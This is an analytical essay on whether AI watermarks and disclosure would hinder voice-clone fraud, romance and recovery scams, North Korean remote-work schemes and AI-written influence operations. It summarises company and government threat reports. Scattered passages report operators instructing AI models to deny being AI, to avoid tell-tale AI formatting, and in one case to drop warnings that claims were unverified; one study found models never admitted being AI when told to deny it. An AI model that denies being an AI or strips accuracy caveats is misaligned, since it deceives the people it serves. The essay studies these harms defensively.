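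Signed metadata is of little use here because it is attached to a file, and a live call has no file. Even a voicemail loses its metadata if the scammer plays the cloned voice into a phone's microphone, because the phone makes a new recording. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the sound, though the heavy compression used by phone networks and apps may still damage it. Signal can't listen to its users' encrypted messages, so the recipient's own phone would have to check for the watermark, using a decoder for each AI company's version.

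The best argument for building detection into phones and meeting software is that it doesn't rely on the victim's suspicion. Experts quoted in The Standard suggested uploading suspicious videos to free detection sites, but the Arup employee had already dismissed his suspicions. Meeting software processes every frame of a call anyway, so it could automatically check for watermarks or other traces of synthesis.

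A warning might not have needed to be fast at Arup either. If the 15 transfers were equal, each was worth about HK$13 million, and a warning two days late could still have saved most of the money. But the detector would need to distinguish impersonation from honest uses of AI, such as translating a caller's speech or cleaning up the sound. Scammers also choose the channel, so they would presumably move to one without a detector.

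This argument rests more on reasoning than on field results. No published account of these frauds reports that a detector stopped a payment. Dark Reading's *Deepfake Audio Scores $35M in Corporate Heist* describes a 2019 fraud in which a manager at a British company sent €220,000 after a call that used a clone of his German chief executive's voice. He became suspicious two days later, when the caller asked for another €100,000 and he noticed that the number was Austrian.

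### Checking the person instead of the voice

The Austrian number was a clue about identity, and it would have been just as useful against a human mimic. Several ordinary checks have this advantage:

| Check | What it establishes | Cloned voice | Human mimic | Authorized AI voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance signal | Whether AI made the voice or picture | Caught if marked and checked | Missed | Flagged, though harmless |
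| Caller authentication | Whether the call comes from the claimed number or account | Caught unless the account is stolen | Caught unless the account is stolen | Accepted |
| Call-back on a known number | Whether the supposed caller made the request | Caught | Caught | Accepted |
| Second approval | Whether another authorized person agrees to pay | Often caught | Often caught | Accepted after a delay |

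Caller authentication needs the least effort from the victim, but it works only if people use a channel that offers it. Goldman quotes Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who advises officials to avoid apps like Signal because they have no way to verify identity. Government phones usually have better authentication tools, according to Axios, but those tools would not have protected a foreign minister who was willing to accept a message from "Rubio" on Signal.

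Goldman also quotes a security executive who recommends hardware keys, small devices that prove who is logging in. They are very good at preventing account theft. But the person making the transfers at Arup was an employee with the authority to make them, and he could have approved every payment with his own key. A key would have helped only if the CFO had needed to use one to make the request.

Calling the real person to check takes little effort and works even against a perfect fake. The Hong Kong police recommend it, along with asking a caller to turn their head and watching for glitches in the picture. The head-turning test will stop working as the software improves. Contact with headquarters exposed the Arup fraud, but about a week too late.

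The New York indictment provides the best real-world evidence for requiring a second approval. According to Brinsa, the group deceived an investment bank employee into authorizing a payment of about $2.85 million in October 2024, but the bank's back office stopped it, for reasons not given in the indictment. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method. This is only one success, but it came after the employee had already believed the fake.

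A second approver has to be able to refuse. At Fideuram the order came from the chairman, and a finance department may find it hard to question him. Brinsa argues that a company should back an employee who holds up a payment even when the caller turns out to be the real boss. This slows genuine payments a little and causes some embarrassment, but it requires no cooperation from AI companies, phone makers or criminals.

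All of these checks compare the caller with a real person whom the victim can reach some other way, so they can't be used when the scammer has invented the person.

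## Fraud through conversation: dating scams and false remote workers

A dating scammer usually invents a person, so the victim has no one real to call back. The scammer talks to the victim for days or months and takes the money once the victim is attached. Language models are good at this kind of conversation, so dating scams should fit Aaronson's claim well, and one recent case fits it almost perfectly.

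Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user.

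Roughly a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, whom the studio paid per message, video call and social media follow. They did the things Claude couldn't do, so that the apps would seem authentic. Sometimes a second AI model wrote their messages too, suggesting three replies from which the worker tapped one. The studio instructed the Claude personas never to disclose that they were automated, and its software tracked users who had begun to suspect it.

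Users had a limited number of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins. They paid because they thought a real person was on the other end, but about three times out of four there wasn't one. The fake CFO at Arup could have been a human mimic, but here the deception consisted of hiding the use of AI.

If the studio had labeled every persona honestly, it would probably have lost most of its customers. Some might have stayed, since people do pay for openly artificial companions, and Anthropic notes that the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. Those customers would have been getting what they paid for, so nearly all of the fraud disappears under the disclosure test.

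### The escort agency and the false lawyers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a scam in which AI played a smaller part. OpenAI calls it Date Bait and thinks it was very likely run from Cambodia. Social media ads targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist at an escort service. The chatbot asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where human scammers and automated software continued the conversation.

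A "mentor," who used ChatGPT to write and translate his messages, then pressed the man to complete a series of "missions." Each cost more than the last. He might buy a VIP card, support his "chosen girl" in a competition, or pay a hotel deposit. Finally the scammers invented a large fee, which they called "the kill." In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an imaginary data error. (That is about $1,200; OpenAI's caption has $12,000, apparently a slip.)

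The man paid because he believed that the women existed and that one more payment would get him a date or a bonus. He didn't need to believe that the receptionist was human, since plenty of real businesses greet customers with a chatbot. Labeling the dating platform's AI-generated announcements, which congratulated clients on their prizes, would have hurt the scam more, because a man who knew that software had written them might have wondered whether there were any clients. Even with the AI use disclosed, the human mentor could have kept much of the scam going.

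The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

The other scam, which OpenAI calls False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Scammers posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms, as real attorneys, and as the FBI's internet crime center, and offered to get the money back. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all of it, then asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit to activate an account. The victims paid because they believed a real lawyer was recovering their money. ASIS International reports an FBI estimate of $1.4 billion in losses to recovery scams in 2025. The FBI's figure for confidence and romance scams is $929 million.

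The false lawyers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. Learning this would give a client little reason to worry, because real lawyers also use AI to draft letters. But the scammers also used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards and attorney registration records. No bar association has a chatbot make its membership cards, so a mark showing that AI generated a card's image would be very good evidence of forgery.

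A victim could also look up the lawyer in the state bar's register, which would expose an invented lawyer. If the scammers had stolen a real attorney's name, the victim would need to call that attorney. The scammers sent victims fake confidentiality agreements to discourage them from asking anyone else.

### AI as a translator for human scammers

Most of the known scams resemble False Witness more than the dating apps. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the scammers the company banned that year mainly fitted AI into methods they already had, typically for translation and writing messages. In one case, people who joined a WhatsApp group found half a dozen supposed investors chatting about their trades. The scammers had produced the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Victims were mistaken about how many people were talking, and labeling each message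 "translated with AI" wouldn't have corrected that.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from inside these operations. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted a victim's messages into ChatGPT, asked for a translation or a reply, and pasted the result into their chat with the victim.

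The researchers heard of no compound that had automated the long middle part of the scam, in which workers build trust. Insiders said this was because trafficked labor was still cheaper than AI. The dating-app studio automated similar conversations in 2026, though it sold coins and didn't need to persuade anyone to make a large investment. Some services help human scammers with single replies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" for romance scams.

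Victims might not stop if they knew the scammer was using an AI translator. Someone who thinks they have met a lonely engineer in another country might find it natural that he uses one, and the scammer could admit it on the first day. The admission would be awkward only if the persona is supposed to be a native speaker. Bad grammar used to warn people about some of these scams, and AI has removed that warning. Labeling the messages as AI-translated might restore a little of the suspicion.

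Scammers seem to think that visible AI use hurts their scams. OpenAI saw operations in Cambodia tell ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. This supports Aaronson's claim, since these people chose to hide the AI. But the request takes only a few words, so a scammer would make it even if it only stopped an occasional victim from having doubts.

### A week with an AI partner

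Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the trust-building itself. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for a study of how people form relationships online, and 22 finished it. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation. The program split long messages into several short ones, added small typos, waited before replying, and got back in touch after a silence.

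At the end of the week, the volunteers reported more trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.007). Each partner had also asked them to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%.

Those percentages correspond to 10 people and 4 people, so the difference in compliance is less certain than it looks. An exact test for paired data gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and 0.18 if none of them did. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool. The human partners did this as part of their regular work at a university and didn't have a professional scammer's months of practice.

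The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so it may have done better partly because it was more attentive. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive." A criminal would benefit about as much from constant availability as from eloquence.

Some volunteers suspected during the week that the partner was an AI, but nearly all persuaded themselves otherwise. One asked directly and accepted the reply that the partner was typing between work projects. The researchers had instructed the program to deny being an AI. In a separate test, they gave similar instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one, in five ways, whether it was an AI. None of the 300 attempts produced an admission.

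Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. It may also be much easier to choose the more machine-like of two partners than to suspect one unprompted. Either way, the volunteers seem to have had enough evidence during the week to identify the AI, but lacked a reason to take that evidence seriously, which a reliable label would have given them.

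The experiment does not measure how much the scam depends on concealment, because no participant knew about the AI before deciding whether to install the app. A third group, told about the AI on the first day, would have shown how much trust and compliance remained.

### Reading a mark in a chat

A single chat message is too short for a detector to find a text watermark, but a dating scam produces many messages. The AI partner in the experiment aimed for 10 to 30 words per message. If messages on the dating apps were about 20 words long, 94 of them would contain roughly 2,500 tokens. A detector would need around 1,500 tokens if the model's typical choice of next token were as lopsided as 90% to 10% and every tenth token had a typo. So a user who could check the whole conversation at once would have a good chance of finding the watermark, even under those conditions.

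Watermark detection is less promising for translated messages. The original text determines much of what the translation must say, so the model has fewer free word choices that could carry a watermark. Scammers also type some messages themselves, and could use a translation program that adds no watermark. Even if a detector found one, the victim would learn only that the suitor had help with the writing.

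The interruption test is again the bigger problem. Anthropic announced its text watermark four months after it observed the dating apps, and OpenAI had not released its own when the scammers in Cambodia were using ChatGPT. To check for a watermark, a victim would have had to copy out the whole chat and find the right detector. WhatsApp, like Signal, can't read its users' messages, so it couldn't have checked for them, and the dating-app studio, which could read everything, was running the scam.

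Anthropic needed to know that people were paying to talk to a human, but no single conversation showed this. The studio was hiding the AI from its users and its purpose from Anthropic.

Filters for harmful messages have the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues tried three of them on 250 artificial conversations modeled on the early stages of romance scams, and none correctly detected any. Early messages in these scams are ordinary small talk, such as asking about someone's day. One of the three filters did catch 97.6% of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands.

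Checks on accounts and payments don't require anyone to know who wrote the messages, though scammers have ways around them too:

| Who can check | What they can look at | How scammers get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App stores | Whether a dating app works and charges as advertised | The studio showed reviewers a different interface and could hide its outside payment route |
| Messaging platforms | Groups of accounts that behave alike | After WhatsApp banned one operation's groups, the scammers blamed false reports by a competitor |
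| Banks | A large first payment to an unfamiliar account | The false lawyers asked for cryptocurrency |
| A friend or another chatbot | The story as a whole | False confidentiality agreements |

Banks are probably the best placed of these to intervene when the victim pays by transfer, as many did in Date Bait. A bank can hold a suspicious payment whether the messages came from Claude, a translator or a trafficked worker, though a victim in love may insist on sending the money.

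Asking a chatbot for a second opinion can help people catch a scam early. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, though this estimate counts uses, not prevented losses. A chatbot can recognize a scammer's story from a screenshot even if a human wrote every word.

### The remote worker

North Korea places state-controlled workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Anthropic found in 2025 that some of them were using Claude to invent work histories, prepare for interviews and do the job once hired. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with having a job.

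Many of the workers seemed unable to write code or a professional email without AI. In prompts that Anthropic reconstructed to illustrate this, workers ask how to use Outlook and what a smiley face means. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. With AI, it can use people who would not have qualified before. This large gain in capability comes from the AI's skill, whether or not the employer knows the worker is using AI.

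The employer is mistaken about both who the worker is and what the worker can do. If the company learned that its new developer writes nearly everything with Claude, the manager still wouldn't know the worker's real name or country. At many software companies, other developers work the same way. The manager might discover the lack of skill, but only by seeing how much help the worker was getting and with what. The manager would learn far more from seeing the question about Outlook than from seeing a watermark on finished code.

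Disclosure matters more during hiring, because an interviewer often wants to find out what the applicant can do alone. Anthropic's report describes real-time AI help with coding tests. Another of its reconstructed prompts is a request for an account of the applicant's experience in simple English, without "AI terms and verbs." An employer who knew about the help might reject the applicant. But the employer might also reject honest applicants who had Claude polish their résumés, or might decide to hire someone who works well with AI.

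After hiring, the quality of the work is a minor part of the harm. According to Anthropic, the workers deliver work that satisfies their employers. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns of stolen data and extortion, and estimates that 85% to 90% of the revenue goes to the North Korean government, which uses it to fund weapons programs. The workers almost always take data, since most have to record their screens for their supervisors. Labeling all AI-written code would not prevent any of these harms.

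The scheme also works with human help instead of AI. The FBI has seen North Koreans get a job and then hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the work for a fraction of the salary. They pay Americans to appear on camera, sit interviews and take drug tests for them. Many keep the employer's laptop running in an American home and control it from abroad. The same operation can use both AI and human helpers. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a cell, infiltrated by the security company Nisos, that used AI in interviews and a set of such laptops in the United States. The scheme is also spreading from programming into healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*.

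The FBI recommends that employers check identity live, ask for several forms of identification, and watch for software or hardware that lets someone control a laptop remotely. It cautions that no single sign is reliable, because many honest remote workers show the same signs, and that aggressive checks could harm legitimate employees. It therefore advises companies to combine many weak signals and to keep checking after they hire. AI use would be one of the weakest of these signals. Even a live identity check can fail when a real American has agreed to sit in front of the camera.

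### When the victim knows about the AI

Some investment frauds don't hide the AI. Malwarebytes' *Scammers use fake “Gemini” AI chatbot to sell fake “Google Coin”* (2026) describes a website on which a chatbot introduced itself as Google's AI assistant, Gemini, and sold a cryptocurrency that Google had never issued. When asked whether 100 coins would make the buyer rich, it predicted that $395 would turn into $2,755. It passed difficult questions to an unnamed "manager," who Malwarebytes suspects was human.

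Visitors to the site knew they were talking to an AI, but they were wrong about who ran it and whether the coin was worth anything. A visible AI label would only have repeated what the chatbot told them. Malwarebytes doesn't identify the underlying model, but if the scammers had built their chatbot on the real Gemini, Google's watermark might have made the sales pitch more convincing.

In other cases the scammers pretend to use AI. The SEC (2025), the American securities regulator, filed charges against four investment clubs and three trading platforms that allegedly took at least $14 million from investors. The clubs, one of them called AI Wealth, won people's trust on WhatsApp with supposedly AI-generated tips, then sent them to the platforms, where no trading took place. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the claim about AI was false.

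These investors would have been safer if they had trusted the AI less. The SEC recommends using its website, Investor.gov, to look up anyone who offers an investment, a check that doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the tips.

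## Propaganda from hidden account networks and from Iran's Lego-style videos

Aaronson's 2022 example of propaganda was someone filling every blog with comments that support Russia's war. This is an influence operation, an organized effort, often by a state, to shift public opinion through content and accounts it controls. A romance scam fails once its victim stops believing, but an influence operation can succeed even if most of its audience is unmoved, so it is less clear what the operator has to hide. In 2026 the operators of several fake-account networks hid nearly everything about them and reached almost nobody, while a small studio in Tehran reached tens of millions of people with obviously AI-generated cartoons.

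### What five covert operations hid

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns by ChatGPT users who were probably in China. The users behind one, which OpenAI calls Data Center Bandwagon, probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write English comments in which supposed Americans blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, based on a regional newspaper's reporting, and their X accounts linked to real news stories. Many Americans do worry about electricity prices, so the posts needed few false claims, and the deception was in attributing the complaints to people who didn't exist.

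The other campaign, Tech and Tariffs, produced comments and political cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army," a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with criticism. OpenAI connected these accounts to another group of X accounts, whose supposed owners complained that their ChatGPT data had leaked. The complaints were false, and as far as OpenAI could tell, ChatGPT hadn't written them.

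Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several operations that used Claude, including one by a French advertising agency called LKM Company. The agency ran about 70 false news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency had Claude write new articles and rewrite real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Its political positions seemed to depend on who was paying. The agency signed the articles with the names of invented reporters.

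Anthropic traced an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts and used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. Its fake news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source. The operators also invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

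In Bangladesh, a single operator ran a program called fake_news_3.py. Each run asked Claude for 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which suggests about 100 runs. The operator said the material was for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." Many of these supporters have limited literacy.

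| Operation | Sponsor | Persona | Coordination | Falsity | AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Hidden, probably Chinese provincial governments | False Americans | Hidden | Little to hide | Hidden |
| Tech and Tariffs | Hidden, probably aligned with the Chinese state | False X users | Hidden | Invented data leak, on linked accounts | Hidden |
| False news sites | Hidden, clients unknown | Invented reporters | Hidden | Slanted and invented stories | Hidden |
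| Malaysian platform | Hidden, clients unconfirmed | False X users and reporters | Hidden | Invented allegations | Hidden |
| Bangladeshi livestreams | None found | None reported | Unclear | Invented news | Hidden |

All five operations hid their use of AI, as Aaronson would have predicted, but disclosing it would hurt some of them much more than others.

Labeling AI text would probably hurt the comment campaigns most. One comment from a worried mother has little influence, but a thousand of them seem to show what the public thinks. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) point out in *When Detection Fails* that the opinions in such a campaign need not be false, because the deception is about how many people hold them. A thousand comments with AI labels would be much less convincing as a sign of public opinion. They would still have some effect, since real people also ask chatbots to write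 their comments, and the labels wouldn't mention China.

Readers of a false news site would learn less from an AI label than from being told that the reporter didn't exist and that a client might be paying for the slant. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, and most of those pages presumably weren't propaganda.

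In Bangladesh, the deception depended mainly on hiding that the events never happened. Labeling the pictures as AI-generated might have helped, because a synthetic picture of an event is poor evidence that it took place. But viewers with limited literacy might need a spoken warning.

Another operation in Anthropic's report fits Aaronson's claim better than any of these. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, made AI avatars to promote the ten-point plan of the group's leader. They styled the avatars as average Iranians, gave them Persian voices and hid that AI had made them. Viewers who knew that AI had made the avatars would realize that the endorsements did not come from average Iranians.

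### How researchers rate reach

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed the six categories that OpenAI and Anthropic use to rate influence operations. An operation's category depends on where its content spreads, which outsiders can observe while the operation is still running.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets within minutes and died out in hours |
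| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the starting community | A pro-Chinese spam network whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | Russian trolls' tweets in a Los Angeles Times article |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | A rock musician's false claim that a Syrian rescue group was fake |
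| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

OpenAI puts the Chinese activity in Nimmo's Category One, and most of the posts it found drew little or no engagement. Anthropic puts the false news sites and the Malaysian platform in Category Two. It puts the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. That rating seems too high, since Category Three requires content to spread into new communities, and Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried the videos.

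Nimmo argues that researchers can't practically measure changes in opinion while an operation is under way, so his scale measures whether the content had a chance to change anyone's mind rather than whether it did. Even hostile news coverage raises an operation's category, because it introduces the message to new people. In 2016 Russian trolls organized two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms. Nimmo puts this in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and an estimated 60 to the counter-protest.

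The scale is also unsuited to operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, and gradual integration into a community. In an operation that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator ghost-wrote testimony about Sudan for two supposedly independent speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. If the diplomats in the room had believed it, the operation could have succeeded without any post going viral.

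### The Lego videos

Explosive Media, a studio in Tehran, started in June 2025 with one-minute Farsi videos about that month's war with Israel, presented by human hosts. Few people watched them. On March 7, 2026, a week into a new war with the United States and Israel, the studio switched to AI-generated videos in English with rap soundtracks and figures that look like Lego. *Iran’s Plastic Propaganda Coup*, from the NUS Middle East Institute, describes a clip in which a plastic Donald Trump fidgets in a war room while missiles, one marked "For Hiroshima," fly toward their targets.

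*Explosive Media*, an analysis by RRM Canada, the Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information campaigns, estimates that at least 83 million users saw the videos in March. The unit thinks the number was probably about 200 million, and notes that platforms kept removing the videos. These figures are rough, and the analysis uses 83 million for both users and total views. If the figure counts views, it represents fewer people. In the unit's view, the videos were probably the most widely viewed foreign information operation of 2026.

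Russian and Iranian state media promoted the first Lego-style video on X within 12 hours of its release. But only 4.38% of the views in March came from accounts located in Russia or Iran, so the unit concludes that state media contributed little to the continuing spread.

Nobody could mistake the Lego-style Trump in Iran's videos for news footage. The press described the videos as AI-generated from the start, so a provenance signal would only have confirmed it, though a viewer might conceivably have thought a human animated them.

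The sponsor was much less clear. Explosive Media denies any link to the state and asks its audience for donations in cryptocurrency. RRM Canada thinks the studio is probably connected to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's Supreme Leader on the country's top security council. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly specific. A man who strongly resembles a regular host of the studio's Farsi videos worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential election. In June 2025, one of Jalili's Telegram accounts shared a video in which that man told users to follow him at Explosive Media. A human-rights researcher quoted in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) argues that, because Iran restricts the internet so severely, anyone with enough bandwidth to make and upload such videos must be cooperating with the government, officially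 or unofficially.

The studio's description of its ties to the Iranian government has shifted. Small Wars Journal reports that one of its leaders acknowledged the government as a "customer." According to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), one of the creators told Chinese state television in an interview posted on November 30 that the group is independent and earns money by selling and licensing its music. He also claimed that a member of the US military donates part of his monthly pay.

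Under the disclosure test, hiding the AI hardly matters here, because the audience already knew about it. Some viewers believed the videos' factual claims even though the AI use was obvious. When American special forces rescued the airman of a downed jet in April, an Explosive Media video showed the Iranian military capturing him, and Explosive Media's spokesman suggested that the rescue was a cover for stealing uranium. A BBC interview reprinted by MyJoyOnline quotes an American TikTok influencer who called the Lego videos "shockingly accurate so far" and repeated that there had been no rescue. RTÉ quotes another TikTok user who had not expected to be "getting my news from Lego videos." These two examples don't show how many viewers believed the videos.

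Hiding the sponsor may have helped more than hiding the AI. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Why Iranian Propaganda Is Getting Uncomfortably Good* notes that even polished Iranian productions used to struggle once audiences saw them as overt state messaging. But when the British channel GB News shared one of the Lego-style videos on TikTok, with a caption calling it propaganda from Iranian state TV, that post also drew many views. Iran's embassies posted memes from their official accounts, and the NUS Middle East Institute reports that these spread widely too, perhaps because people share jokes they like regardless of who made them.

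### Why the difference in reach doesn't identify a cause

These cases don't show either that openness works better than concealment or that AI made Explosive Media successful, because too many other things differed between them.

The studio's history comes closest to a fair comparison, since the same group made videos with human hosts and with AI figures. But when it replaced the hosts with AI figures, it also changed from presenters speaking Farsi to music and jokes in English. Farsi news clips would not have amused many Americans, with or without AI. The studio then added TikTok, where it got most of its views, to its original Telegram and Instagram accounts.

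Iran's videos also benefited from being about the war. 404 Media (2026) cites a Pew poll in which 61% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict, so many viewers already agreed with the message. The Chinese campaigns were about grid auctions and tariffs, and posted on X from accounts, many of which had few or no followers. To Vima's *How Iran is gaining ground in the information war* attributes the videos' appeal to humor and a toy recognized worldwide, both of which a comic strip about electricity capacity prices lacks.

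The way researchers find these operations also exaggerates the contrast. AI companies can ban an operator before the content has an audience, and Anthropic did so in several cases. Covert operations that succeed may also be the hardest to detect. Explosive Media drew attention because it succeeded, and equally open efforts that nobody watched would have gone unstudied. Tehran also has a reason to exaggerate the videos' effect. According to IranWire, outlets close to the government say the videos have broken a global media empire's control over the narrative.

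Nobody has shown how many people the videos persuaded. McNeil calls their influence unclear, and the NUS Middle East Institute suspects that many people forwarded them without taking them seriously. To isolate the effect of openness, someone would have to show similar people the same video with and without information about its origin.

### Claude as an editing desk for Russian state media

AI mostly saved labor on the Lego videos, allowing a studio of fewer than ten people to produce animated music videos quickly. Some Russian state media staff used Claude for the same reason. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users prepared material for outlets such as Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and social media posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor wrote pieces in Latin American Spanish. Another user,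 employed by a state-owned outlet, produced tickers, captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

These outlets already had professional editors and established audiences. Claude let one person do work that would normally take a team. If RT had announced that AI wrote its captions, viewers would have seen the same captions on the same channel. Some might have trusted them a little less, as experiments with AI labels suggest, but RT would still have saved labor.

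The staff had better reasons to hide where their claims came from, and that some were unverified, than to hide their use of AI. They passed Russian claims through a chain of outlets so that the outlets seemed to confirm one another. In one case Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Readers would not have learned from an AI label on the article that those claims were unverified.

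A related operation in the Central African Republic did try to hide the AI. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to write material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and told the model to avoid formatting typical of AI text. The content was meant to pass as the work of a local journalist. Listeners might have been curious to learn about Claude, but the more important secret was that a Russian was choosing the talking points. Anthropic rates this operation Category Four, higher than any of the five covert operations, and notes that the operations in its report reached their widest real audiences through state media such as radio and television.

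### Could a platform find the accounts in bulk?

The strongest argument for using watermarks against propaganda is that platforms could check for them. A reader sees one comment, but X or Facebook could check every post and discover that thousands of supposedly unrelated people were publishing one model's text. The platform could then investigate the accounts, and it has time to do so because a campaign runs for weeks and each comment does little harm by itself. Susser and colleagues make a related proposal to measure watermarks across a whole platform.

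AI has made such a tool more valuable. Investigators have traditionally caught networks by finding many accounts that posted the same words. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that language models make such surface clues easy to avoid, since a model can word each post differently. A watermark could let investigators link the posts again.

Testing short posts together can reveal a watermark that is too weak to detect in any one of them. Anthropic found an operator in Kenya who requested political tweets from Claude in batches of exactly 50. Suppose that each tweet had 30 tokens and a watermark like Aaronson's, and that the model chose each token from two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A single tweet would score only 1.4 standard deviations above unmarked text, which is too low to identify it. The whole batch would score nearly 10 standard deviations above.

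But the platform has to know which posts to pool. If the operator posts each tweet from a different account, no single account stands out. The platform could pool posts by hashtag instead. If the campaign wrote 50 of 1,000 posts under a hashtag and people without AI wrote the rest, the combined signal is only about 2.2 standard deviations, too weak to reveal the campaign. If the campaign wrote 500 of them, the signal rises to about 22. Bulk detection can therefore find a campaign much more easily when it writes a large share of the posts in a conversation.

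Slogans can make human-written posts look watermarked. A repeated phrase produces the same secret numbers every time, so a detector that scores every repetition counts the same coincidence many times. Suppose 1,000 people without AI paste the same slogan into posts of 30 tokens, and one token in it happens to have a secret number (r) of 0.99. That token alone raises the combined score by about 21 standard deviations. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) recommends counting each repeated stretch only once. It also recommends choosing a secret key that gives well-behaved results on unmarked text, because common phrases can still distort the test. A platform could easily do both.

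Honest users are a harder problem because they can behave as one might expect a propaganda account to. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks to check 995,629 LinkedIn posts for AI writing. Each post had at least 50 words, because shorter ones gave the detector too little text to score. The users who relied most on AI posted more often than those who relied on it least (5.3 times in nine months against 3.9) and asked readers to share their posts more than twice as often. The frequent posting and appeals to share mostly came from professionals promoting themselves.

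As with authorized voice clones, honest use of AI makes a detector's flag less informative. If a platform had 20 million honest accounts that post mostly AI-written text and another 100,000 run by covert operations (both numbers are invented), only about one in 200 accounts flagged by a perfect detector would belong to an operation. A flag might be more informative for political posts, because the heaviest AI users on LinkedIn wrote about politics much less than the lightest users did (1.6% of posts against 5.9%). But LinkedIn is a professional network, and the pattern may not hold on X.

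Detection mistakes would also affect some groups more than others. Wu and colleagues found more AI writing among authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than among those in the United States and Britain. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that a detection system that learns from its own false alarms may suppress legitimate minority voices. It suggests testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots do.

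A separate watermark for each customer would distinguish honest users from a single operator running many accounts. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) studies schemes in which each user's text can be marked with a different key. Thousands of accounts posting text marked with one key would be very strong evidence of coordination. Even the Bangladeshi operator, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, would have posted text marked with only 29 keys.

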